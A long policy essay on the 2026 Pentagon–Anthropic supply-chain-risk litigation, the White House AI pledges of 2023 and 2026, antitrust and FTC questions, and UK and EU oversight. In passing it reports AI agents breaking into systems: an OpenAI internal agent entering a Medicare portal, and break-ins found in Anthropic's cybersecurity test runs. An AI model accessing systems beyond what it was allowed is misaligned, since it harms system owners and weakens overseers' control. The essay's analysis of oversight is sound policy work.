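The Pentagon's best reason for doing more than cancelling its own agreement with Anthropic is that its contractors may also use Claude. If a missile maker designs its guidance software with Claude, Anthropic's terms affect the missile as well. Michael asked on CNBC on 20 November who was in the Pentagon's supply chain "besides weapons developers", according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He said Anthropic's terms ruled out weapons development and battlefield management, but RedState reported that Anthropic had allowed weapons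 development. Both could be right if Michael meant contractors using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which has stricter terms than the Pentagon's version.

### Anthropic's case

Nobody disputes that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. Amodei repeatedly offered to help it move off Claude if it did. But the Pentagon used a law it rarely invokes instead of winding down the relationship through ordinary procurement, as the administrative law blog Notice & Comment pointed out in May. Anthropic sees this as punishment for its terms and for defending them in public.

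The Pentagon had already tolerated the limits for two years, during which it gave Anthropic Top Secret clearance and a $200 million agreement. In its own records, the Pentagon identified no supply-chain risk from Anthropic before 2 March 2026. Anthropic says it never tried to limit the use of its technology in an ad hoc way, and Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any role in approving operations beyond the two limits and the exceptions to them.

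A manufacturer often knows better than the customer what a product can't do safely. When an aircraft maker sets a maximum take-off weight, people don't treat that as a veto over the air force. Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons fits this comparison fairly well, since the company was making a claim about reliability. The limit on surveillance fits less well, because Claude might be very capable of surveillance, and Anthropic was applying its own view of what the law should forbid rather than the law as it stands.

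The government's behaviour also makes it hard to believe that officials saw Anthropic as a threat. Three days before Hegseth declared the company a danger, he considered declaring it essential to national security. Michael was still negotiating after the formal determination. In April, the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, began to deploy Anthropic's Mythos model, according to news reports cited by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The Pentagon also used Anthropic's models to support operations in the war with Iran.

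The Pentagon can answer part of this. It might need Claude for a few months while it replaces the model, but not want to depend on it for years. That would explain the phase-out, but not the negotiations or the interest in Mythos.

The Pentagon's argument justifies refusing to buy Claude on Anthropic's terms, and probably telling contractors to keep it out of weapons. It doesn't justify Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings with Anthropic. The government's lawyers didn't defend that ban and conceded that no statute allowed it.

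### Two laws, two rulings

Lin ruled on 27 August that the actions before her were unlawful. On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation 2–1.

| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | Rita Lin | Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, with Karen Henderson dissenting |
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which covers the Pentagon's national security systems | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of a 2018 law on supply-chain security |
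| Who may pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Bad motive | Required | Not required |
| Role of Anthropic's speech | A substantial motive for the government's actions | No causal connection |
| Lack of advance notice | Violated the Constitution | Harmless |
| Milder measures | No sign that the Pentagon considered any | Pentagon had shown that none would do |
| Outcome | Designation and wider bans unlawful | Exclusion from Pentagon work upheld |

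Both laws let the Pentagon exclude a supplier without the usual procedure for barring a contractor, and they define the risk in similar terms. Section 3252 covers the risk that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system. Section 4713 covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce unwanted function, "extract data, or otherwise manipulate" it.

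The parties agreed that Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks and says so openly. Under § 3252, Judge Lin had to decide whether this made the company an adversary engaged in something like sabotage. She held that the law applies to covert acts and hacks, and that a supplier doesn't become a potential adversary by asking probing questions or insisting on its terms. Otherwise, the Pentagon could apply the statute to any company it found too difficult to trust.

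Section 4713 does not require anyone to be an adversary, so the case depended on whether Anthropic "manipulates" Claude. The majority held that it does, because the company deliberately shapes what the model will and won't do. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the judges read "manipulate" in its plain sense, which doesn't require a bad motive. Katsas accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions", but wrote that the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He considered the manipulation a "certainty", not just a risk.

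Anthropic argued that the words around "manipulate" narrow its meaning. When a law lists sabotage, malicious functions and then anything that "otherwise" manipulates, a reader can reasonably expect the last item to resemble the others. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that Henderson agreed in her dissent that § 4713 requires the same kind of malicious intent as § 3252. The majority's best textual reply is that Congress attached "maliciously" to only one verb in the list when it could have attached it to all of them.

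Anthropic seems to have the stronger argument about the law's purpose, though the majority has a decent argument about its wording. If any deliberate design choice counts as manipulation, almost every software company manipulates its own product. A supplier's remaining protection is the Pentagon's duty to show that exclusion is necessary and that nothing milder would work. The majority deferred heavily to the Pentagon on that too. According to Steptoe, it asked only whether the decision was reasonable and held that courts should resolve doubts about the law in the government's favour, because national security was at stake.

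Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) asks whether a cloud company could now become a supply-chain risk by saying it will cut off a government customer that doesn't pay. That example fits the majority's reading well, which is troubling. The firm's other example, a logistics company that won't send staff into a war zone without protection, is weaker because the law concerns information technology.

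The courts also differed on the risk posed by Claude's technology, though both accepted that Anthropic couldn't reach a model already installed on a Pentagon system. Lin thought this left Anthropic no riskier than many other software suppliers, since the Pentagon tests each new model and decides when to install it. The D.C. Circuit thought it was enough that Anthropic trains the models and could put new restrictions into later ones.

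### Whether the Pentagon punished speech

The wording of the two laws doesn't explain why the courts disagreed about free speech. Both courts considered largely the same events, and both accepted that Anthropic had engaged in protected speech and suffered for it. Lin found that the speech was a substantial motive and that the government hadn't shown it would have acted the same way otherwise. The D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term.

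Lin had strong evidence from the officials' own words. Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". Michael's memo was an assessment of software, but he wrote in it that the risk had grown because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin also noted that nobody had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public.

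The best evidence for the D.C. Circuit's view is Hegseth's ultimatum on 24 February. He made the threat in a meeting, two days before Amodei's public refusal, and tied it to a contract term. On its face, the ultimatum would have let Anthropic avoid the designation while continuing to criticize him freely.

If Anthropic had refused quietly, it would probably still have lost its place in Pentagon systems, because Hegseth had decided in January that every AI contract needed the new language. But the president probably wouldn't have ordered every federal agency to drop the company, and Hegseth probably wouldn't have told contractors to cut all ties with it. The two courts may each be roughly right about the part of the government's response they reviewed. Lin ruled on the sweeping public bans as well as a designation, while the D.C. Circuit reviewed only the narrower exclusion from Pentagon work.

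### The case in December 2026

The Pentagon can exclude Claude under the D.C. Circuit's decision, but other agencies can still use it because of Lin's ruling. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Anthropic argues that the panel gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also says the Pentagon did not give it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required.

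The government opposed the request on 18 November. It argued that the case raises no legal question broad enough to need the full court (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court doesn't seem to have ruled on the request by early December.

Full courts rarely agree to rehear a case, but Anthropic's chances look better than usual. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, points to three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that had favoured the executive branch. Anthropic's case also drew a dissent, and a California ruling reached the opposite conclusion about the government's motives.

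The exclusion applies unevenly. A contractor has to remove Claude only if a Pentagon contracting officer tells it to in writing, according to Mondaq. To apply the exclusion broadly, the Pentagon must post a formal exclusion order on the government's contracting website, according to Steptoe. It had not done so by 19 October. Michael said in November that the Pentagon was no longer using Claude for "war activities".

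### What the other companies accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified networks within hours of Trump's post. It published parts of the contract, which lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's models for "all lawful purposes" but bars them from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI said it would run the models only in the cloud, keep its own safety filters and involve employees with security clearances. After criticism, it added wording against the intentional use of its models for domestic surveillance of Americans.

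Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater" in an internal memo that leaked to the press. He was judging a competitor on the day Anthropic lost its largest government customer, but the companies' agreements do differ on autonomous weapons. Pentagon policy allows such weapons but requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" and, for some systems, approval by senior officials. A weapon that met those conditions could comply with OpenAI's contract and still breach Anthropic's limit.

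OpenAI's filters also stop a model from doing certain things, so under the D.C. Circuit majority's reading of § 4713, OpenAI manipulates its product too. But the Pentagon accepted OpenAI's arrangement and rejected Anthropic's. The law gives a supplier little protection if the Pentagon changes its mind.

xAI accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified systems in February, according to press reports. Google provided the first model on GenAI.mil in December 2025. Hegseth's remark that other suppliers had never raised Anthropic's concerns may have been a negotiating line, but he clearly had companies ready to replace it.

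### How much leverage the Pentagon had

In February 2026 Anthropic said its revenue was running at $14 billion a year. The Pentagon agreement had a ceiling of $200 million over two years, which averages to at most $100 million a year, or about 0.7% of that revenue. A company growing as fast as Anthropic could lose that much without changing its plans.

The designation threatened much more revenue, because it also affected companies that sell to the Pentagon. Suppose these companies provided a tenth of Anthropic's revenue, or $1.4 billion a year. If they stopped using Claude only for their Pentagon work, and that work made up a tenth of their use, Anthropic would lose $140 million a year, already more than the Pentagon agreement was worth. If they obeyed Hegseth's original post and ended all dealings with Anthropic, it would lose the whole $1.4 billion.

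Read literally, the ban on "any commercial activity" would also have affected Anthropic's suppliers. Amazon and Google sell cloud services to the Pentagon, and both invest in Anthropic and rent it computing power. They would have had to choose between the military and Anthropic. If both had chosen the military, Anthropic would have lost their data centres and probably could not have trained frontier models.

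Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". The company was trying to prove harm, so this may be a high estimate. More than 100 business customers had contacted Anthropic, worried about the designation. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year had already moved its work for the Food and Drug Administration to a competing model, although the designation covered only the Pentagon.

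The courts and the government's lawyers have since narrowed the threat. Justice Department lawyers told the California court that the designation at issue there wouldn't stop contractors from using Claude for non-Pentagon work, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. The remaining exclusion also applies only to work on particular contracts. But a contractor has to make a "reasonable inquiry" into whether Claude is used in that work, and a large firm might find it simpler to ban Claude altogether than to prove that two teams use different tools.

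This power has the most influence over companies it hasn't yet been used against. A smaller developer that sells to several defence contractors would risk much more than Anthropic did by refusing a Pentagon demand. Trade associations told the California court that their members feared similar treatment without any prior findings or process. A supplier with that fear may accept terms it thinks unwise, and officials would then never hear its objections.

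Anthropic didn't give in, and it could still raise money. It sold $81.3 billion of shares in November, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. The shares fell back towards their offer price the next day. Michael repeated on television that morning that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk, but the shares had started falling before he spoke.

The Pentagon's leverage also depends on having a good substitute. In February it could turn to OpenAI, xAI and Google. By April the government wanted Mythos, and senior White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together. Michael told CNBC in May that Mythos was "a separate national security moment", which the government was handling apart from the dispute over Claude.

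## Meetings between leaders and the pledges they produce

Agencies test models and sign contracts, but company leaders also deal directly with presidents and cabinet members. Some of the most important American decisions of 2026 began that way. The June export directive against Anthropic apparently followed a phone call from Amazon's chief executive, and OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 two days after Altman discussed it with Lutnick.

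Leaders also use meetings to announce public pledges. Biden got one from seven companies in July 2023, and Trump got another, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, from six in September 2026. Neither pledge included a penalty for breaking it.

### What a meeting adds and leaves out

Leaders can act faster than agencies. On 29 September 2026, Trump had lunch with technology executives and posted a signed safety agreement, the Accord, the same day. The agencies had needed about two months to write the framework for the June order. Somebody must have drafted the Accord before the lunch, perhaps in a hurry, since the line under Trump's signature read "Unites States", according to The Standard's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?*. A chief executive can also commit a whole company on the spot, which the employees who deal with CAISSI usually can't do.

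The leader who calls the meeting largely sets the agenda. For two weeks before the lunch, the industry had been arguing about whether to slow down, after Amodei published an essay in favour of slowing down. But the Accord contains nothing about the pace of development, as the AI critic Gary Marcus pointed out in Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked*. Trump talked at length that day about replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence".

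A promise made beside the president also gets far more attention than a memorandum with CAISI. Voters and journalists can remind the company of it later, and rivals can point out if the company hasn't kept it.

Private conversations between leaders rarely leave a public record. Reporters had to piece together the phone call behind the June directive from unnamed sources, and accounts of the government's reasons still differ. A chief executive may also not know what the company's engineers have found, or may not bring it up. Altman met Australia's acting prime minister in September without mentioning the Medicare break-in.

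Competitors who don't attend these meetings have no say in the pledges. More than 30 people attended Trump's meeting, but only the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed. Microsoft, which trains its own models, sent representatives but didn't sign. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, also attended, according to Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026). The six signatories have agreed to write safety standards together, and smaller developers might later have to meet standards that suit companies with thousands of employees.

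### The commitments of July 2023

On 21 July 2023 Biden announced commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), lists eight. The companies would:

- have their own staff and outside experts attack new models to find dangers (red-teaming)
- share information about risks with each other and with governments
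- protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft
- reward outsiders who report flaws
- help people recognise AI-made sound and images
- publish reports on what each important new model can and can't do
- study harms to society, such as discrimination
- use AI on problems such as cancer and climate change.

Where a commitment mentioned particular models, it covered only those more powerful than anything released by July 2023, so it did not cover a company's next model if that model was still less powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4.

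Eight more companies joined in September 2023, including Nvidia, IBM and Palantir. The text they agreed to, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), covered any model more powerful than the company's own best, so a company behind the leaders had to include its next big model. But it also had more qualifications. For instance, companies had to give significant attention to the listed dangers only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". Apple joined in July 2024, bringing the total to 16.

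The White House called the commitments "only a first step" towards binding obligations, and the companies meant to keep them until regulations covered the same issues. Trump rescinded Biden's executive order in 2025 but not the commitments, so they arguably still stand.

The commitments included outside testing but didn't specify who would audit the companies or hold them accountable, as AP noted that day in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* (PBS, 2023). Ben Buchanan, who helped write the commitments, says in Sanger's *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model* (2026) that the Biden administration knew pledges alone wouldn't be enough, so it followed up with an executive order.

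### How far the companies kept them

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. For 16 companies, that made 480 answers. Two of the researchers answered every question separately, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 75.6% of the answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

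The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83.3% (25 of 30 points), and Apple lowest, with 13.3%. Of the companies that later signed the Accord, Anthropic scored 80.0%, Google 76.7%, Meta 66.7% and Nvidia 50.0%. These four and OpenAI averaged 71%. xAI never signed the 2023 commitments, so it has no score.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. The paper gives the average for this commitment as both 17% and 22.9%, but only 17% fits its scores for individual companies. On sharing information with governments, only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point, because of their memoranda with the US AI Safety Institute, and testifying before Congress didn't count.

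A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, not that the company broke its promise. Only the commitment on public reports required companies to publish anything, and a company might sensibly choose not to disclose how it protects its weights. But some scores are generous. The average for marking AI-made content was 92.2%, partly because companies that don't make audio or images passed automatically. The average among the eight companies that do was 83.9%.

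The study also can't show how much the pledge changed what companies did. Every company got the point for describing what its models can do, but companies have a commercial reason to do that anyway. Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges specify what evidence would show that a company has kept them, and that companies report publicly on their progress, for example after six months, but the Accord includes neither measure.

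### The Accord's four layers

The Accord's full title is "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The text is under 400 words long, and The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of it.

**Internal controls.** The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially for cybersecurity, biological and chemical dangers. It also ensures that its models don't "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". These controls apply during training as well as after release, so they would cover internal models like the OpenAI agent that got into the Medicare portal. The June order probably doesn't cover internal models, and the 2023 red-teaming commitment was about public releases.

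**An internal team.** Its members check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.

Under the Accord, an external auditor or evaluator independently assesses only whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended". Auditors of companies' financial controls normally also check whether a control is well designed. A company could therefore pass with a weak control, as long as it operates as intended.

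Anthropic found three break-ins when it reviewed about 141,000 cybersecurity test runs. A company with the same number of runs and a policy of checking a random 1% of them would have only about a 3% chance of finding even one of three break-ins (1 − 0.99³). An auditor could still truthfully report that the control was operating as intended.

A board committee of independent directors oversees the work, receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and makes sure the company fixes the problems they find. The committee could matter more than it seems, because it can overrule a chief executive who wants to release a model early.

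Sanger reported that the companies had also agreed to let outside experts work inside them, with the power to raise the alarm. None of the four layers includes this. Amodei and Altman had separately promised something similar earlier in September.

| | Commitments of July 2023 | Accord of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Seven at first, 16 by July 2024 | Six |
| Length | Three pages | One page, plus signatures |
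| Models covered | Mostly models stronger than any yet released | Frontier models, in training and in use |
| Outside checks | Experts attack models before major releases | Auditor checks whether the company's controls work |
| Reports to the public | For each important new model | None |
| Information for governments | Companies "work toward" sharing it | None |
| Security of model weights | Included | Not mentioned |
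| Board oversight | None | Independent committee |
| Penalty | None | None |
| Future laws | The pledge is "only a first step" towards them | They "may make sense" over time |

The Accord is stronger on how a company organises its safety work. The 2023 text is stronger on what outsiders get to see.

### "Should" and "will"

The sentence that introduces the four layers begins "we believe each company should implement". Connor Martin, who used to negotiate binding agreements with companies for the US Treasury, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* that a government lawyer would immediately strike out "believe" and "should", because nobody could ever show that a company had broken a commitment worded that way. He found "will" only near the end, where the companies say they "will meet regularly" to establish safety standards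 and best practices.

Martin is right about that sentence but a little hard on the document. Its last paragraph returns to the controls and audits, with the pledge that "each of our companies are committed to doing this" whether or not the law requires it. A company with no external auditor in 2028 could hardly claim to have kept that pledge. But the Accord contained no dates in September, so a company could have claimed for a long time that it was still working on it.

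Much of the wording is also vague. Nautilus reported that Luiza Jarovsky, an AI governance specialist, told her readers that the text includes no definition of "alignment" or "robust internal controls" and no way to measure them. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, objected that the companies can "define what counts as safety", according to MercoPress' *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026).

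### The deadlines of 3 December

On 3 December 2026 members of the Super Intelligence Force met representatives of all six companies. The White House announced the results, which CNA reported:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will put its internal controls in place.
- By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum standards for those controls, and each "will aim to" have its board committee meet to review compliance.

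This is an improvement because in January anyone can check whether a company has hired an auditor by asking for the auditor's name. The wording is also firmer, since the companies "agreed" to hire auditors and "committed" to minimum standards. Only the date for the board committees is stated as an aim.

The steps are in an odd order, however. The auditors are due a month before the minimum standards, so they may start work without knowing what the standards require. A board committee that meets in January might also have to review compliance with standards its company has only just adopted. The companies will presumably write the standards themselves, at the meetings they promised in the Accord.

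### A test from foreign investment

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which the Treasury leads, reviews foreign purchases of American companies. It can approve a risky purchase on conditions, such as a requirement that the buyer keep Americans' data on servers in the United States. By law, such an agreement must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. Martin, who was deputy director of the committee, uses this test to judge the Accord.

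An agreement is *effective* if keeping it would reduce the danger. The internal controls and the team that checks them could do so, since companies found several accidents of 2026 only when they searched old records. But each company decides how thorough its controls are, and Martin argues that nothing in the Accord changes the commercial reasons to put money elsewhere. He writes that a company will move staff and computing power to safety only if the next dollar spent there earns as much as the next dollar spent on making models more capable. Anthropic had an operating loss of $8 billion in 2025 on revenue of $4.6 billion, so it has little to spare for work that customers don't pay for.

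Outsiders can verify that a company has an auditor and a board committee, but not that its controls work, because the auditor's findings go to the board and the company doesn't have to publish them. Representative Ro Khanna wants the auditors to report to a federal agency instead, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026).

To monitor an agreement, somebody has to keep checking after the first deadline. CFIUS can require a company to pay for an outside monitor whom the government approves. Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains that the Accord has no government-appointed auditor and no common testing method. The task force can ask the companies about their progress, as it did in December, but they don't have to answer.

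Nobody can enforce the Accord directly, and a company that ignores it faces no stated consequence. By contrast, the government can fine a company that breaks a CFIUS agreement.

The comparison is a bit unfair to the White House. CFIUS has bargaining power because the president can block the purchase if the buyer refuses the conditions. No law let Trump stop the six companies from training models if they refused to sign. His administration does have export controls, which it used against Anthropic in June, and it could refuse to buy from a company without an auditor. So far it hasn't tied either power to the Accord.

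### Whether the FTC could enforce a pledge

A voluntary promise can have legal consequences. The FTC has long treated some broken promises to customers as deception, even when no law required the company to make them. One precedent is the Privacy Shield, a 2016 arrangement for sending Europeans' personal data to the United States. Joining was voluntary, but the FTC brought cases against some companies that falsely claimed to follow its rules.

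The claim has to be specific enough to be false, and it has to matter to customers. "We believe each company should" would be hard to use in court. The statement that the companies "are committed" to the controls would be easier to use, and the December deadlines would be easier still. The easiest case would be against a company that told hospitals in February that an independent auditor was checking its models when it had never hired one. A case against a company that hired an auditor and had an accident anyway would probably fail.

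The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind, so it gets an order against the company and can seek a fine if the company breaks the order. Facebook settled privacy charges with the FTC in 2011 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating the settlement.

The FTC would also have to be willing to act. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has a leading role in the Super Intelligence Force, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). He would be suing a company over a pledge that the president has praised as "self-policing". State attorneys general have similar powers and more independence from the White House. Anthropic, which has been publicly traded since November, might face a greater threat from its shareholders, who can sue if it misleads them about its safety controls.

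David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, also cites existing laws in response to criticism that the Accord has no force. Critics reply that these laws apply only after the damage is done, The News International reported. An FTC case would likewise start only after the company had broken its promise, and it could take years.

### Whether the pledge leads to a law

The Accord left room for later legislation, stating, "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." Biden's White House was more definite in 2023 and called for new laws and enforcement. But Congress passed no law on frontier safety, and Biden's executive order lasted only until Trump took office.

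Legislators now have more precedents to draw on. Crowell & Moring reports that the FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, includes many of the Accord's principles, that Illinois requires safety audits, and that California passed laws in October to set up a process for validating AI auditors. A company that already has an auditor and a board committee has less reason to fight a law that requires them. It may even want such a law, so that its competitors have to pay for them too.

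A pledge can also give politicians a reason not to legislate. House Speaker Mike Johnson, who attended Trump's meeting, called for voluntary commitments while other members of Congress introduced bills with mandatory safeguards. Sacks praised the Accord as "far better than waiting years for some international agreement". Marcus thinks the companies were really agreeing "not to be regulated". It is too early to know which effect will be stronger, but the experience of 2023 suggests that a pledge alone doesn't lead to a lasting law.

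The French lawyer Eric Barbry told AFP that voluntary codes "cannot simply be brushed aside", especially when more people are calling for regulation. The December deadlines partly support his view. A month after the Democrats won both houses of Congress, the companies accepted firmer terms than they had signed in September.

### Antitrust law

The companies' clearest promise in the Accord is to meet regularly and set standards. This promise may get them sued under the Sherman Act of 1890, which bans agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. The legal risk differs between agreements about safety and agreements about pace.

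An agreement on how to test models is fairly safe under antitrust law. Courts weigh the benefits of such a standard against the harm to competition, and companies in industries from electrical goods to aviation have written safety standards together for decades. The AI companies would run into legal trouble if they used a standard to keep out a rival or discussed prices at the same meetings.

An agreement to slow down is much riskier, because it resembles a deal between competitors to sell less, which courts normally condemn without weighing its benefits. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a safety argument from an association of engineers, which had banned its members from competing on price because it thought that cheap work would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court held that such an argument was no defence. And in 1969 the Justice Department sued carmakers for agreeing to delay the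 development of pollution controls, so an agreement about research can get companies into trouble too. (The carmakers were delaying something that protected the public, whereas AI companies would claim to be delaying something that endangers it.)

Companies want an agreement because slowing down alone is expensive. Suppose a three-month pause would save each of two rival companies $2 billion in avoided accidents. If both pause, each loses $1 billion in delayed sales and comes out $1 billion ahead. If only one pauses, it loses $5 billion as customers leave and comes out $3 billion behind, so neither will pause alone. If they agree to pause together, they also have to check on each other, because a company that secretly kept going could win the other's customers.

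By June, Anthropic had raised the idea of a coordinated and verified pause. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warned that antitrust law might prevent such a pause. In September, Amodei asked the US government to waive antitrust restrictions so that the companies could cooperate on safety. He also wanted regulation of all American frontier companies, with transparency, third-party audits and permanent evaluators inside them.

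Trump's signature on the Accord could suggest that his antitrust officials won't object to the meetings, though Martin thinks this is unclear. Even a firm promise from the Justice Department wouldn't fully protect the companies, because private plaintiffs can also sue and win three times their losses. By late October, some had filed antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development, according to Crowell & Moring. The suits may fail, but fear of them could keep companies from cooperating in legal ways.

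A company can still slow down on its own. The day before the lunch, OpenAI called off the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns. A law requiring every developer to pause would also avoid the problem, since companies that obey the same law aren't conspiring.

The Trump administration may also have a way to protect an agreement without going to Congress. A section of the Defense Production Act gives companies a defence against antitrust suits when they carry out a voluntary agreement that the government has approved for national defence. The government used it in 2020 to let companies coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. The attorney general would have to find that no agreement less harmful to competition would serve the purpose, and it isn't obvious that developing AI more slowly counts as national defence. The companies would also have to negotiate with antitrust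 officials in the room and someone taking a full transcript.

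## How the relationship differs outside the United States

All six companies that signed the Accord are American, so most other governments deal with companies whose engineers, records and chief executives are abroad. These governments can't easily search an office or question a researcher, but they can offer a company something useful or threaten its local sales.

China is different because it has companies close to the frontier. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S et al., 2026) cites independent assessments that put the leading Chinese systems about three to eight months behind the strongest closed American models in mid-2026.

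### Britain

Britain's best-known AI developer, Google DeepMind, has its headquarters in London, but Google bought it in 2014. British ministers can now block foreign takeovers of AI companies under a 2021 law on national security and investment, which came too late to apply to the DeepMind purchase.

In 2025, Britain signed a memorandum of understanding with each of three companies instead of passing a law on frontier models. By their own terms, all three memorandums are voluntary and not legally binding.

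The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities*, signed in February 2025, is mostly about using AI in public services. Anthropic also agreed to continue its research with UK AISI, and the two sides planned to track AI's effects on the economy using the company's data on how people work with Claude.

OpenAI promised less in the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (July 2025), where the word "may" comes before nearly every specific plan. For example, the collaboration "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information with UK AISI and OpenAI's participation in the government's zones for data centres.

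Google's promises are the most specific. Under the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), published in December, the company gives UK AISI "priority technical access to its frontier models". It also shares information on signs that AI progress is accelerating, on economic effects and on new security risks. British scientists get priority access to research tools such as AlphaGenome, which predicts the effects of genetic mutations. The arrangement lasts 36 months. But the text doesn't define "priority", so Google could keep its promise by providing a model either a month or a day before release, with its safeguards on or off.

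The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) signed a separate research agreement with Google DeepMind at the same time. AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* lists two initial topics: reading a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, and studying AI's effects on the economy.

Britain has gotten good access to models through these arrangements, even though it can't compel a developer to hand one over. UK AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview within weeks of its announcement. At the time, the European Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos and still had no access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI*. Britain's access is most likely due to the skill of UK AISI's staff, which makes their tests worth having.

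Critics worry about what Britain gives up in return. Foxglove, a British campaign group, called the OpenAI memorandum "hopelessly vague" when it came out, and warned that the government's store of public data would be very valuable to the company. Quinn's *UK Gov Deepens AI Ties With Google in DeepMind Deal* describes the country's ties to Google as controversial.

The vagueness is easy to confirm from the text, but dependence is harder to judge. The critics' case is supported by the fact that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology signs the memoranda, runs UK AISI and chooses suppliers. It selected Anthropic to help build an assistant for the government's website, GOV.UK. The assistant will at first help people find work and training, and Anthropic presents the project as building on its memorandum. All three memoranda are worded to keep them separate from procurement, and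 there is no sign that Anthropic won the work improperly. Still, a minister who wanted to criticise Anthropic would be criticising a company that supplies the department and lets the department's institute test its models.

Britain also depends on Washington. Read literally, the June export directive on foreign nationals also covered UK AISI's testers, regardless of what Anthropic had promised them. The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding*, a US–UK technology agreement, commits both countries to advancing the partnership between their testing institutes and exchanging staff, which may make a future cut-off less likely.

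A British frontier model would reduce this dependence but cost billions of pounds. A law requiring access would cost far less, but it couldn't guarantee the close cooperation that UK AISI had from OpenAI on GPT-5.

### The European Union

The European Commission, the EU's executive, has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. General-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, can do many kinds of task. The Commission's AI Office handles enforcement.

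The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission take increasingly severe measures against AI developers. It can request documents and information under Article 91. If those aren't enough, it can evaluate the model under Article 92 and request access to it through an API or to its source code. Under Article 93, it can ask the developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The maximum fine for a large company, 3% of worldwide turnover, would have been about $138 million for Anthropic in 2025. Losing access to the EU market could easily cost more. If a company earned 15% of its revenue in the EU, about ten weeks out of that market would cost it as much as the maximum fine.

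The Commission used the first of these powers, requests for information, three weeks after getting them. The requests went out on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents AI companies before the AI Office. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* had already reported the requests on the 26th. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, published that weekend.

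One set of questions went to developers of advanced models and covered how they secure their models, how outside experts evaluate the models and how the developers monitor them after release. The other set, about copyright, went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published a summary of their training data.

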